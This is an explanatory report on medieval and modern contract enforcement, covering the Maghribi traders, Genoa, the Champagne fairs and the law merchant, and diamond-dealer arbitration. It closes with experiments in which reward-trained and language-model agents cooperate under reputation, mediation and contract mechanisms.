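The two sides also disagree about outsiders. Edwards and Ogilvie list partnerships with Muslims, including one that traded oil in Sicily, as proof that the group was not closed. Greif finds that their references involve six to ten Muslim partners and agents, compared with at least 550 Maghribi ones. Dealings with Muslims were therefore rare, which fits his model. But Greif goes too far when he denies that his 1989 article described an exclusive group. The definition Edwards and Ogilvie quote from it includes an implicit contract that "each coalition merchant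 will employ only member agents".

Both sides cite the historian Jessica Goldberg's study of the letters, but she is closer to Greif on enforcement. Greif quotes her finding that traders relied more on the merchant community than on the legal system for enforcement, particularly in agency. In 2011 she wrote that the evidence for reputation "cannot be so easily dismissed" as Edwards and Ogilvie suggest. In her reading, Abun cleared his name but still had little success in keeping or finding associates. If so, the traders did punish him, but inaccurately, because the punishment outlasted the accusation. Unlike Greif, she thinks the traders' phrase for "our people" referred to Arab Jewish traders in general and that the Muslim authorities played an important part in promoting trade.

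Both sides have moderated their claims. In 2008 Edwards and Ogilvie called the legal system the traders' main means of enforcing contracts, but Greif notes in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* that by the final version they thought the evidence too thin to say how much the legal system mattered. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts informally, but insist that it was neither exclusive nor clearly defined. Greif now accepts that the relevant group may have been wider than the Maghribis, and that not every member had to hear of every offence.

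The evidence supports a network in which news of misconduct reached people outside the quarrel, and some of them acted on it. This private order went beyond two traders threatening to stop dealing with each other. The evidence for a closed coalition whose members all boycotted the same cheats is much weaker. The letters also do not show that merchants shunned cheats for the reason given in the model, which is that a cheat would demand a higher wage, and the merchants may have done so simply out of distrust.

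### Why Genoa did things differently

Genoese merchants also sent goods abroad with agents who could cheat them. Greif argued in 1994, and again in his 2012 reply, that a Genoese merchant who caught a cheat dismissed him or took him to court, and other merchants did not get involved. He attributes the difference from the Maghribis largely to culture. The Maghribis held "collectivist" beliefs and expected everyone to respond to an offence, while the Genoese held "individualist" beliefs and expected only the victim to respond. Either expectation can sustain itself, since a merchant gains from boycotting only if others boycott too.

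Several differences in business practice fit this account:

| | Maghribi traders | Genoese traders |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat traders who were both merchants and agents | 71% | 21% |
| Use of outsiders | Muslims were 2% of agents in Greif's sample | Non-Genoese carried or received at least 18% of the value sent through agents, 1155–1164 |
| Family business | Relatives worked together but usually kept separate accounts | Permanent family firms spread in Italy from the thirteenth century |
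| News about other people's agents | Common in letters | Largely kept private |

In a coalition, merchants should prefer agents who have capital of their own, because other members can withhold that capital if an agent cheats. Where only the victim punishes cheating, a merchant does better by employing his agent for longer, so that the agent has more to lose. A family firm that outlives its founder can offer this longer employment.

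Edwards and Ogilvie reply that Maghribi practice resembled that of European merchants, who also combined reputation with law, and they find no evidence that the Maghribis were more collectivist. Greif's evidence for the beliefs themselves is thin, because the religious ideas he cites are only distantly related to deciding whom to trust with a cargo. These are the Muslim duty to put wrongs right, the Jewish idea that all Israel is responsible for one another, and the individual's central place in Christian theology.

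The sources also differ, since the Geniza preserved letters, which are full of gossip, while Genoa's notaries preserved contracts. Some of the contrast between the two groups would therefore probably appear even if they had behaved identically. Greif's best evidence that the Genoese kept quiet about cheats comes from one Genoese family's letters from the sixteenth century, some four hundred years after the period he compares.

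Differences in courts may explain the contrast without any appeal to culture. Greif himself argues that Genoese courts could enforce agency contracts in ways that the Maghribis' courts could not, and merchants with better courts have less need of a boycott. He replies that the Genoese still dealt with cheats one by one when their courts were weak, but this relies on the same sixteenth-century letters. The contrast is therefore fair evidence that traders with a similar problem can settle on different institutions, but weak evidence that their beliefs were the cause.

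### What a shared reputation needs

The arrangement in the worked example could easily fail. It depends first on merchants knowing who each agent is. If a cheat could move to another port under a new name, he would find work as easily as an honest man, and the wage needed to keep agents honest would rise from 10 back to 100. The Maghribis' names, birthplaces and relatives made it difficult to change identity. An experimenter who gives artificial agents permanent names has met this condition for them.

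News has to be fast and accurate. Suppose a cheat can find one more post and steal another 100 before the news spreads. Discounted, his two thefts are worth 190, so the wage needed to keep him honest rises from 10 to 19. The wage also rises to 19 if an honest agent has a one-in-ten chance in each period of permanently losing his good name through a false report. Edwards and Ogilvie give reasons to doubt both the speed and the accuracy of the merchants' news. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died, and many letters contain angry denials of other people's stories.

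The group also needs a boundary, so that members know whose reports to trust and whom to expect in a boycott. Greif argues that members had good reason to ignore accusations from outsiders, who could otherwise have blackmailed agents. The group must be large enough for a merchant to replace an agent who cheats, but small enough for news to travel. Migration had left the Maghribis with a circle of people who knew and wrote to one another, and on Greif's account the coalition grew out of that circle rather than being designed. Traders without such a circle, like many of those who met at the Champagne fairs, needed some other source of information. A boundary can also do harm, as when guilds used theirs to keep out competitors.

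Finally, future trade must be worth more than a theft. If δ fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the honest wage would rise from 10 to 50, and many ventures would become unprofitable. The Maghribis lost their future trade when European fleets drove them out of the Mediterranean and, at the end of the twelfth century, the Muslim rulers of Egypt forced them out of the Indian Ocean trade. They then merged into the wider Jewish community, and the coalition disappeared.

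## Private courts and records of judgments

The Maghribi traders heard about cheats from people they already knew, but merchants at the Champagne fairs often dealt with strangers. These fairs were the centre of international trade in Europe in the late twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Merchants brought samples and sometimes traded on a promise to deliver or pay later. A merchant who broke his promise might already have left the fair, with no need to return. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked whether a judge could have kept such merchants honest without any power to make them pay. They compared cases in which traders know everything about one another, nothing, or only a single entry on a judge's list.

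### When everyone knows everything

In their game, two honest traders get 1 each and two cheats get nothing. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets α, which is more than 1, and the victim loses β. Subtracting 1 from every payoff of the two traders who exchanged parcels by post gives this game with α = 2 and β = 1.

Suppose traders change partners every round, but everyone knows what everyone else did in the previous round. A trader in good standing is honest unless his new partner broke the rules in the previous round, in which case he cheats that partner. The offender has to trade honestly while being cheated, and is then back in good standing.

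A trader might be tempted to cheat an honest partner. That brings α now and a loss of β next time, instead of 1 both times. Honesty pays if

1 + δ ≥ α − δβ, so δ must be at least (α − 1)/(1 + β).

Having cheated, he might also try to escape his punishment by cheating again. He would then get 0 now, because both partners cheat, and lose β next time. If he accepts the punishment, he loses β now and gets 1 next time. Accepting it pays if

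−β + δ ≥ −δβ, so δ must be at least β/(1 + β).

A fully informed community can therefore sustain honesty if

δ ≥ max[β/(1 + β), (α − 1)/(1 + β)].

For the parcel traders, both terms equal 1/2, the same threshold as for two players who meet every time. Changing partners therefore doesn't change the threshold if everyone has the news.

Players in this game punish willingly because they gain α by cheating an honest partner, but a real boycott usually means giving up a profitable deal. Milgrom and colleagues answer that a merchant who fails to punish becomes an offender himself, and his next partner will punish him.

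### When nobody knows anything

At the other extreme, two endless lines of traders move past each other in opposite directions. Each pair meets only once, and no trader knows what a partner did before. Nothing a trader does can affect how later partners treat him, so cheating always earns more. In every equilibrium, everyone cheats at every meeting.

Patience doesn't help here, because the result holds for any δ. Cooperation fails for lack of information, since partners in the informed community can be honest even though they too may never meet twice.

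### A judge with a list

Milgrom and colleagues keep these strangers but add a judge, who can record judgments but cannot collect them. Each trade now has six steps:

1. Each trader may pay Q to ask the judge whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. Both partners learn who asked and what the judge answered.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader who asked in step 1 may complain to the judge, at a cost of C.
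4. If the complainant was honest and the partner cheated, the judge orders the partner to pay J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs him f(J), which is at least J and may be much more if he has to sell land or send money a long way. Refusing costs nothing at the time.
6. The judge adds any unpaid judgment to a permanent list.

Traders deal honestly only if both have asked and neither is on the list. Otherwise they cheat each other and get nothing, which amounts to refusing to trade.

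If a cheat who has just lost his case pays the judgment, he can go on trading and earn 1 − Q each time. Those future earnings are worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) today. If he refuses, he earns nothing from then on, so he pays if f(J) is no larger than the value of his future trade.

The victim must also have a reason to complain, which he does if J is at least C, or equivalently if f(J) is at least f(C). Finally, cheating and then paying must not be profitable. Honesty brings 1 and cheating brings α − f(J), so f(J) must be at least α − 1. Together these give the condition

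(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

The award has to be large enough to deter cheating and to be worth claiming, but small enough that a cheat would rather pay it than give up trading.

Traders also need a reason to pay Q when nobody is on the list. The Maghribis got their news free with their letters, but these traders must pay to ask. Milgrom and colleagues therefore make asking a condition for complaining later. A trader's partner can see whether he asked, and will cheat him if he did not, because he would have no means of redress. Traders therefore pay the fee to protect themselves, which also helps to keep known cheats out of trade.

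The judge's list also saves effort, because a trader only has to learn whether his partner has an unpaid judgment, instead of finding and questioning the partner's previous partners. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, contrasts this with blockchains, shared digital ledgers that can store every transaction anyone has made, and calls that much information overkill. A ledger also cannot settle whether a late cargo counts as cheating. Milgrom and colleagues assume in their model that the judge always settles this correctly, which leaves out one of the harder parts of running a court.

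### What cheap records would change

In each of the three numerical examples that Milgrom and colleagues give, half the value of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim. The last column below, added for this report, applies their formula to a case in which asking and complaining cost nothing, as digital records might nearly allow.

| Gain from cheating, α | Cost of asking, Q | Cost of complaining, C | δ in their example | δ needed if Q and C are zero |
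|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

In the third example, cheating brings seven times as much as an honest trade. Half of any payment is lost, so the cheat must pay 6 for the victim to receive 3. A complaint costs 3, so f(C) is 6, and α − 1 is also 6. The cheat's future trade is worth 0.67 × 0.9/0.1, or 6.03. An award of 3, costing him 6, just satisfies the condition. The award covers only what the victim spent on complaining and none of his original loss, which must be more than 5 under the model's assumptions.

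Free records would lower the required δ in this example only from 0.90 to about 0.86. If δ is the chance of another trade, a trader would need to expect about seven trades in all instead of ten. Free complaints make no difference by themselves, because α − 1 is still 6. Free enquiries help because a trader with a clean record then keeps his whole profit instead of two-thirds of it, but his future trade must still be worth more than the extra 6 he could get by cheating. The fall in δ is larger in the other two examples, where the temptation is smaller. Cheap records would thus save traders a good deal of money, but they would do little to deter people who can gain a lot by cheating and expect to trade only a few more times.

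### A judge who wants a bribe

A judge who controls traders' reputations can use that power to extort bribes. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, the judge can threaten to report an unpaid judgment against a trader with a clean record unless the trader pays a bribe.

In the equilibrium they describe, traders expect a judge who has taken one bribe to demand another at every later trade and leave them no profit. A trader who pays therefore has no future earnings to protect, so he cheats his present partner and ignores the judgment. Refusing means missing one trade but keeping future ones, so a trader refuses if the future trades are worth more. The judge then loses his fee for that trade and gains nothing, so he has no reason to make the threat.

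For a trader to refuse even a tiny bribe, his future trade must be worth at least α − Q. This is stricter than the α − 1 required for honest trade, so a group can be patient enough to trade honestly under an honest judge and still be open to extortion by a corrupt one. None of the three examples meets the stricter requirement. In the third, future trade is worth 6.03, but a trader who paid a token bribe and then cheated would get almost 6.67. To resist extortion, the traders in the three examples would need a δ of about 0.75, 0.83 and 0.91.

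The judge could also take money from a guilty trader in exchange for hiding an unpaid judgment. The trader could then cheat again with a clean record and share the proceeds with the judge. Milgrom and colleagues thought this was probably the hardest kind of corruption to prevent, and they did not solve it.

### Who enforced contracts at the fairs

The Champagne fairs inspired the model by Milgrom and colleagues, though they did not claim that the fairs matched it in detail. The fair authorities controlled entry, so merchants did not have to look up each partner. They could assume that anyone inside had no unpaid judgments. Milgrom and colleagues say the authorities also locked up cheats, which the judge in the model cannot do.

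Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) reviewed the historical evidence in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* and concluded that the fairs had no private judges. The fair-wardens, who judged many of the disputes, were officials of the counts of Champagne. The counts had begun to appoint them by the 1170s, and by the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could also choose among the count's ordinary courts, town courts and church courts. One priory in Provins had jurisdiction over the first seven days of the autumn fair and was so busy that it regularly sat until midnight on the last day.

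The counts had good reason to provide all this, because the fairs earned them a great deal of money. When a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to Provins in 1148, the count demanded compensation from the regent of France and complained that such an injury would ruin his fairs.

Milgrom and colleagues allowed that a judge might be a local official, so the count's appointment of the wardens does not refute them. A more serious objection is that a warden could seize a debtor's goods whatever other traders did, whereas in the model the judge matters only because other traders shun people on his list.

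Debtors who had left Champagne were harder to reach. After about 1260 the wardens wrote to the authorities where the debtor was, and after at least three letters they could threaten to ban that place's merchants from the fairs. Greif uses the fairs as an example of communities policing their own members to avoid collective punishment. Edwards and Ogilvie object that the ruler's officials imposed the bans, and did so on places whose courts had refused to help. When the mayor of London declined to act against a Florentine debtor in 1299–1300, the wardens threatened the merchants of London rather than those of Florence. Edwards and Ogilvie also found only two mentions of bans before 1260, neither for an ordinary merchant's debt, so bans cannot explain the fairs' first eighty years of success.

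Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that in those years a debtor could escape the courts of Champagne only by staying away for good, and so losing the most profitable market in Europe. He would pay if his debt was smaller than the value of that trade, which is the same comparison that a cheat makes in the model. They also think it very likely that merchants used informal reputation alongside the courts. The evidence therefore counts against private judges, but it is compatible with the idea that future trade kept people honest.

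Public enforcement had its own danger, since a ruler with enough power to enforce merchants' contracts could also rob them. The French crown took over Champagne in 1285, and in January 1297 its officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. The crown also repeatedly extracted money from Italian merchants, evidently valuing immediate revenue more than the future of the fairs. Taxes from five of the six yearly fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9 and 1,760 by about 1310. Edwards and Ogilvie attribute the initial collapse to these royal policies, and wider warfare later made it permanent.

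### Whether merchants had a law of their own

Writers use "law merchant" both for the judge in the model and for a body of commercial law that merchants supposedly made for themselves, which has caused some confusion. Milgrom and colleagues, relying on earlier legal writers, stated that by the end of the eleventh century this body of law governed most commercial transactions in Europe by uniform standards. Such a law would have given strangers a shared definition of cheating.

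Most historians now reject this claim. According to Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, archival research has found virtually no evidence of a universal customary law of merchants. The term *lex mercatoria* occurs in medieval England but not on the Continent, and the English sources use it almost entirely for special procedures, not for rules about what a contract required. Edwards and Ogilvie find no mention of it in the courts that merchants used at the fairs.

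The idea also has weaker scholarly support than its many citations suggest. Later writers often trace it to the German legal historian Levin Goldschmidt, but Dyble points out that Goldschmidt never used the term in his 1891 history and warned against overstating how uniform the rules were. The English scholar William Mitchell attached the term to Goldschmidt's ideas early in the twentieth century. In the 1960s the jurist Clive Schmitthoff added the claim that this law was independent of states, which Dyble considers even less plausible.

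Merchants had customs, and courts sometimes applied them. *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (Kadens, 2004) argues that these customs worked within a framework of public police power and might have failed without it. *The Medieval Law Merchant* (Kadens, 2015) goes further and argues that merchants had little need for a special law, because local governments already protected their legal rights.

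The model's conclusions follow from its assumptions and do not depend on this history. But the fairs are no longer evidence that merchants ever built such a system for themselves.

### The diamond dealers' club

The Diamond Dealers Club in twentieth-century New York ran a better documented private tribunal, which Bernstein (1992) studied in *Opting Out of the Legal System*. The club's 2,000 members handled about 80 per cent of the rough diamonds entering the United States. Dealers made binding agreements with a handshake and the words *mazel u'broche*, a wish for luck and blessing. Sellers often gave buyers thirty or sixty days to pay, roughly the time it took to cut a stone, so a dishonest buyer could do a lot of damage.

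Everyone who joined the club agreed to take disputes with other members to its arbitrators, who were dealers elected by the membership. If the loser paid promptly, the club kept the case secret. If he had not paid within ten working days, the club posted his name and photograph on its premises and informed the other bourses, or trading clubs, in a world federation of twenty, which had all agreed to enforce one another's judgments. As in the model, the public record contained only unpaid judgments.

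The club also had to deal with problems that the model leaves out. Its arbitrators used written trade rules, custom and their own experience to decide what counted as cheating. They gave no reasons for their decisions, and dealers could not predict the outcome of complicated cases. Bernstein thinks this encouraged people to settle. Members brought roughly 150 disputes a year, and she estimates that 85 per cent ended in a compulsory conciliation stage, although the share would be slightly lower based on her figure of thirty to forty judgments a year. The arbitrators could also protect a dealer's reputation. When one dealer mislaid a stone and accused another of stealing it, they ordered the accuser to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity.

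Permanent exclusion was also less useful than in the model, because an expelled dealer had nothing left to lose and might sue the club. The arbitrators therefore preferred to suspend members.

State courts and a religious community also backed this system. New York's courts upheld the agreement to arbitrate, so a member could not take his case elsewhere. The winner could also ask a court to confirm an award, which gave it the same force as a court judgment. Dealers rarely needed to do this, perhaps partly because the loser knew they could. Orthodox Jewish members also risked a ban from their religious community if a rabbinical court ruled against them. The case is good evidence that publishing unpaid judgments can work, but it doesn't show that the list would have been enough without this backing.

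Richman (2017) reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that trust among diamond merchants has since eroded and that they have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

### When courts replace reputation

Milgrom and colleagues thought that states eventually took over because public courts were cheaper. When a court can seize property, traders no longer all need to pay the fee Q before every deal, and the saving grows with the volume of trade. *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2014) argues that the shift depended on the kind of trade rather than the amount.

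In one model, traders stand around a circle, and the distance between two of them represents how much they differ in location, knowledge or background. Traders close together meet more often and hear more of each other's news. A community punishes a cheat by refusing to deal with him. A court can force him to pay, but it has less information about the trade than the community does, so a victim with a good case will sometimes lose.

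Going to court is worthwhile only if enough money is at stake. In Masten and Prüfer's numerical example, an honest deal between close neighbours earns 1, and suing costs 1. The victim of a cheat ends up 1.5 worse off than if the deal had gone well, and has a 45 per cent chance of proving it. He can expect to recover only 0.675, less than the cost of suing, so he doesn't sue. Suing becomes worthwhile only when the deal is about one and a half times as large. Courts therefore tend to suit valuable trade between people who differ a lot, while reputation suits smaller deals among people who hear about each other.

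Reputation helps a weak court, because a cheat who might win his case still risks losing future partners. But an effective court weakens reputation. A trader who knows that a court will make a cheat behave next time has less reason to turn him away, so the cheat loses fewer deals. Some trades that are too small to take to court, and that reputation used to protect, then stop being safe.

Masten and Prüfer use this to explain why merchant courts in Europe gave way to state courts. Larger and safer ships made it profitable to trade a wider range of goods at more ports, and so with less familiar people. The capacity of the largest cargo ships roughly doubled at the end of the twelfth century and kept growing for centuries. In China and India, ships stayed smaller, the goods changed less, and merchants continued to rely on kinship and trade associations. A lack of state power alone cannot explain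 this difference from Europe, because merchants in China and India relied on these ties even under strong empires.

The European part of the argument is weaker because it starts from the disputed history of the law merchant. Masten and Prüfer found surprisingly little documentary evidence that the threat of ostracism made merchants obey their courts, though they add that an effective threat would rarely need to be carried out. The Champagne fairs also fit their sequence poorly, because the counts' officials were already regulating them in the 1170s, before the larger ships appeared.

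Their point that courts weaken reputation doesn't depend on that history, and it complicates the removal test for institutions. If an experimenter removes a court from a group that also shares reputations, its members may become more careful about whom they deal with. Cooperation might then fall only a little, even if the court had been preventing a lot of cheating.

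## Artificial agents given reputations, mediators and contracts

To keep one another honest, merchants had to gather news, agree on what counted as cheating and find a way to punish cheats. An experimenter can provide artificial agents with any of these things and see whether they cooperate. In the one experiment that compared several arrangements, agents cooperated most when the experimenter also supplied the enforcement. Earlier work with reward-trained agents helps explain why.

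### Labels that nobody uses

In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) gave ten agents a nearly perfect reputation system. The agents met at random to play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner a larger benefit. Each agent carried a public label, 0 or 1. After every meeting, a central rule assigned 1 to agents that had cooperated with a partner labelled 1 or defected against a partner labelled 0, and assigned 0 to all others. This rule rewards punishing cheats as well as helping honest partners. When the benefit is 5, models in which agents copy their more successful neighbours predict at least 70 per cent cooperation under this rule.

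Agents that learned from their own rewards mostly defected. With a benefit of 5, they did hardly any better than under a rule that gave everyone the same label. Even with a benefit of 10, cooperation reached only about 40 per cent.

A good label is worth having only if other agents respond to it. Early in training they act more or less at random, so an agent labelled 1 receives no more help than an agent labelled 0, and cooperating just costs 1. Agents learn to defect before the labels have come to mean anything, and after that no single agent gains by taking notice of them. Suppose instead that a share s of the population already cooperates only with partners labelled 1. A good label then brings an extra 5s, on average, at the next meeting. With the discount factor of 0.99 that the researchers used, earning the label pays if

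0.99 × 5s ≥ 1, so s must be at least about 0.2.

Anastassacos and colleagues found the same figure in the experiment. When they fixed a fifth of the agents to cooperate only with partners labelled 1, the rest reliably learned to do the same.

The fixed agents also settled what the labels meant. The number 1 has no inherent link to honesty, so a population could cooperate just as well by helping only partners labelled 0. The researchers also tried a different remedy, rewarding each agent partly for how well its strategy would do against a copy of itself. Most agents then paid attention to the labels, but they sometimes split over which label meant a partner should be helped, and cooperation did not exceed 75 per cent.

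The agents did worse still when they had to assign the labels themselves. After each meeting, a randomly chosen third agent judged the other two and earned nothing for judging well. Without help, the agents did not learn to cooperate. Fixing the behaviour of half the population raised cooperation among the learners to only 30 per cent, while both remedies together raised it to 80 per cent. The agents then usually settled on a cruder rule that judged others only by whether they cooperated, so an agent who defected to punish a defector was also labelled bad.

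### Agents that want a good name

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, got better results by building a concern for reputation into the agents' reward. Groups of five played the video game Clean Up, where each apple picked earns one point. Apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns nothing, so every player would rather pick apples while others clean. The researchers subtracted between 2.4 and 3 from an agent's reward for each unit its cleaning fell below the group's average, and between 0.16 and 0.20 for each unit above it.

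When agents could see who had cleaned, they cleaned more and collected more apples than when contributions were anonymous. Groups drawn from 120 human players showed the same difference. The agents also learned on their own to take turns cleaning, as the human groups did, rather than divide the river into territories. Groups that took turns more consistently earned more.

The result supports one condition of the merchants' arrangement, that people must know who did what. It is weaker evidence about enforcement, because an agent that cleaned too little lost points through its own reward function, whether or not any other agent responded, whereas a merchant who cheated suffered only if others turned him away. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in a later version of the study, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, that self-interested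 agents without some such modification do not learn to cooperate in social dilemmas. They also leave open whether a wish for a good reputation drove the human players. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), the designers also decided what reputation would do, but there it changes how much weight agents give to social information while they learn and does not directly reward cooperation.

### Contracts that cannot be broken

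Another approach is to let agents change the payoffs. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, allowed one agent to propose a contract, meaning a set of payments between agents that depend on what they do. The contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it. Their example is the parcel traders' game with 3 subtracted from every payoff, so it works equally well with the original numbers. Suppose the traders agree that anyone who defects pays the other 1.5:

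| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns half a unit more than defecting, whatever the other trader does. Any payment above 1 would have a similar effect. Both traders accept the contract because it gives them 2 each instead of 1. They don't need to meet again or know anything about each other.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts can sustain cooperation in many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. If agents can observe everything that matters and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium in which nobody relies on an empty threat maximizes the group's total reward. The proof assumes that only one agent can propose a contract, and the result may fail if more than one can. The sole proposer can keep the whole gain, leaving the others no better off than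 without a contract.

In the experiments, groups of two, four and eight agents reached full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Clean Up was harder, because agents had to choose among contracts before they had learned how to behave under any of them. The researchers solved this by first training the agents under randomly chosen contracts. Letting agents give each other gifts did not solve the dilemmas, because an agent that has already received help has no reason to give anything in return.

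The agents had little to invent, because the researchers wrote each contract and left only one number blank, such as a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of rubbish removed from the river. The software then adjusted the rewards automatically, so there was, in the researchers' words, "no concept of 'breaking' a contract". A merchant in Fustat would have valued this automatic enforcement more than any other part of the arrangement.

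### Four mechanisms compared

Each of these studies tested one arrangement on agents built for it, so their results are hard to compare. Language-model agents can read the rules of any game, so in CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested the same models on the same dilemmas under different arrangements. The six models, all from 2024 and 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and kept the games' usual names out of the prompts.

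The models played four dilemmas:

- Prisoner's dilemma: the parcel traders' game, with the same payoffs.
- Public goods game: each of three players can keep one unit or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally. A player who contributes gets back only half a unit of its own contribution.
- Traveller's dilemma: two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the dearer one earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller gains by undercutting the other by one, until both charge 2.
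- Trust game: one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds. Both get 10 if the first invests and the second shares. If the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the first gets nothing. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.

With no mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated with any regularity, about half the time in most games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. The researchers then added one mechanism at a time.

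Under repetition, the same players met again and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. Under reputation, players changed partners at random every round. In one version they saw their partner's recent record. In another they also saw how that partner's former partners had behaved, and so on through the chain of earlier partners.

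Under mediation, a player could let a mediator choose its move, and everyone knew the mediator's plan in advance. A good plan is to cooperate for all players if they all delegate, and otherwise to defect for those who delegated. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one player delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out, because it then faces a defector. Under contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on their moves.

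The agents wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts. Each agent proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each agent then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator, or whether to accept the winning contract.

The table puts average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates:

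| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, richer history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
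| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the score equals the share of moves that were cooperative. In the trust game, it measures only how often the first player invested, because the two players' payoffs add up to 20 after any investment, whether or not the second player shares. Reputation's best score, 0.67, came in the trust game, so it doesn't measure how many of those investors were cheated.

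Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation, contracts, repetition and the richer form of reputation can all sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, though the last two require a high enough chance of another round. Everyone defecting is also an equilibrium under every mechanism. The differences in the table therefore come from what the models managed to find and carry out.

Voting probably helped mediation and contracts a lot, because a group needs only one member to come up with a good proposal. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the other player did, and in the public goods game 94 per cent did. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a good mediator.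 Reputation lacks the advantage of voting, since every agent has to interpret its partner's record for itself.

The averages also don't show who gained, and a contract can make a group richer while one member gives up more than its share. Under contracts in the public goods game, Gemini without reasoning earned 1.64 and Qwen3-30B earned 1.78, though full cooperation would have given every player 1.5. Claude earned 0.85, less than the 1 it would have had if nobody had contributed. Its results varied widely between runs, but the researchers describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

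### Why more history did worse

The version with the richer history scored lower in all four games, although in theory the extra information should have helped. Suppose B defected against A in the last round. B may have cheated an honest partner or punished a known cheat, and only A's own record can show which. A rule that spares those who punish cheats depends on telling the two apart.

One explanation, which Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, is that the models could not make good use of the extra history. A contract states how the payoffs have changed, whereas an agent given a history has to work out what past moves predict and how to respond. Under reputation, 58 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions, far more than under any other mechanism. In further runs of the prisoner's dilemma, showing the models fewer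 past rounds tended to raise cooperation.

In the first round, before any agent had a record, every model except the two versions of Gemini defected between 50 and 100 per cent of the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Models then defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. Because partners changed constantly, an early defection could lead players an agent had never met to defect against it. Cooperating did little to help an agent either, because the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

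When given reputations, the models also cooperated more if further rounds were less likely. A merchant weighing future trade against the gain from cheating would have cooperated less, which suggests that the models were not reasoning as the theory assumes.

The agents also had no way to agree on what the records meant. Tewolde mentions this as a possible cause, and Tewolde and colleagues leave the study of reputation with a built-in norm to future work. Traders in the model by Milgrom, North and Weingast didn't have this problem because the judge's list recorded only unpaid judgments. Language models might do well with such a list, since they can already interpret a record of unpaid debt. The reward-trained agents also had a simple label, but they had to learn from scratch why it mattered.

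### What selection changed

The averages above treat all six models as equally common. In practice, people might switch to whichever model earns most, and Tewolde and colleagues imitated this with replicator dynamics. They started with equal shares and ran 1,000 steps:

| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
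| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, when there was no mechanism, but favoured models that cooperated with each other when there was one. It changed only the mix of models, so the models themselves did not learn. A high score at the start did not guarantee survival. In one public goods example under contracts, Qwen3-30B began with the second-highest earnings and ended with the second-lowest as the population around it changed.

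Repetition gained the most from selection, reaching almost full cooperation without an enforcer. The researchers could not run the same calculation for reputation, because players changed partners too often to give each pairing of models its own payoff. It is therefore unknown whether selection would have made reputation effective too.

### Reputation with a choice of partner

Reputation, which needs no outside enforcer, did worst in CoopEval, and the two best mechanisms, mediation and contracts, both assume that commitments bind. These results seem to count against Greif's account of the Maghribi traders, in which shared news and the threat of losing future work kept agents honest, but the comparison was uneven. The mediator always carried out its plan and contract payments were always collected, at no cost to anyone, a service medieval merchants did not have. CoopEval shows that language-model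 agents make good use of perfect enforcement when they have it.

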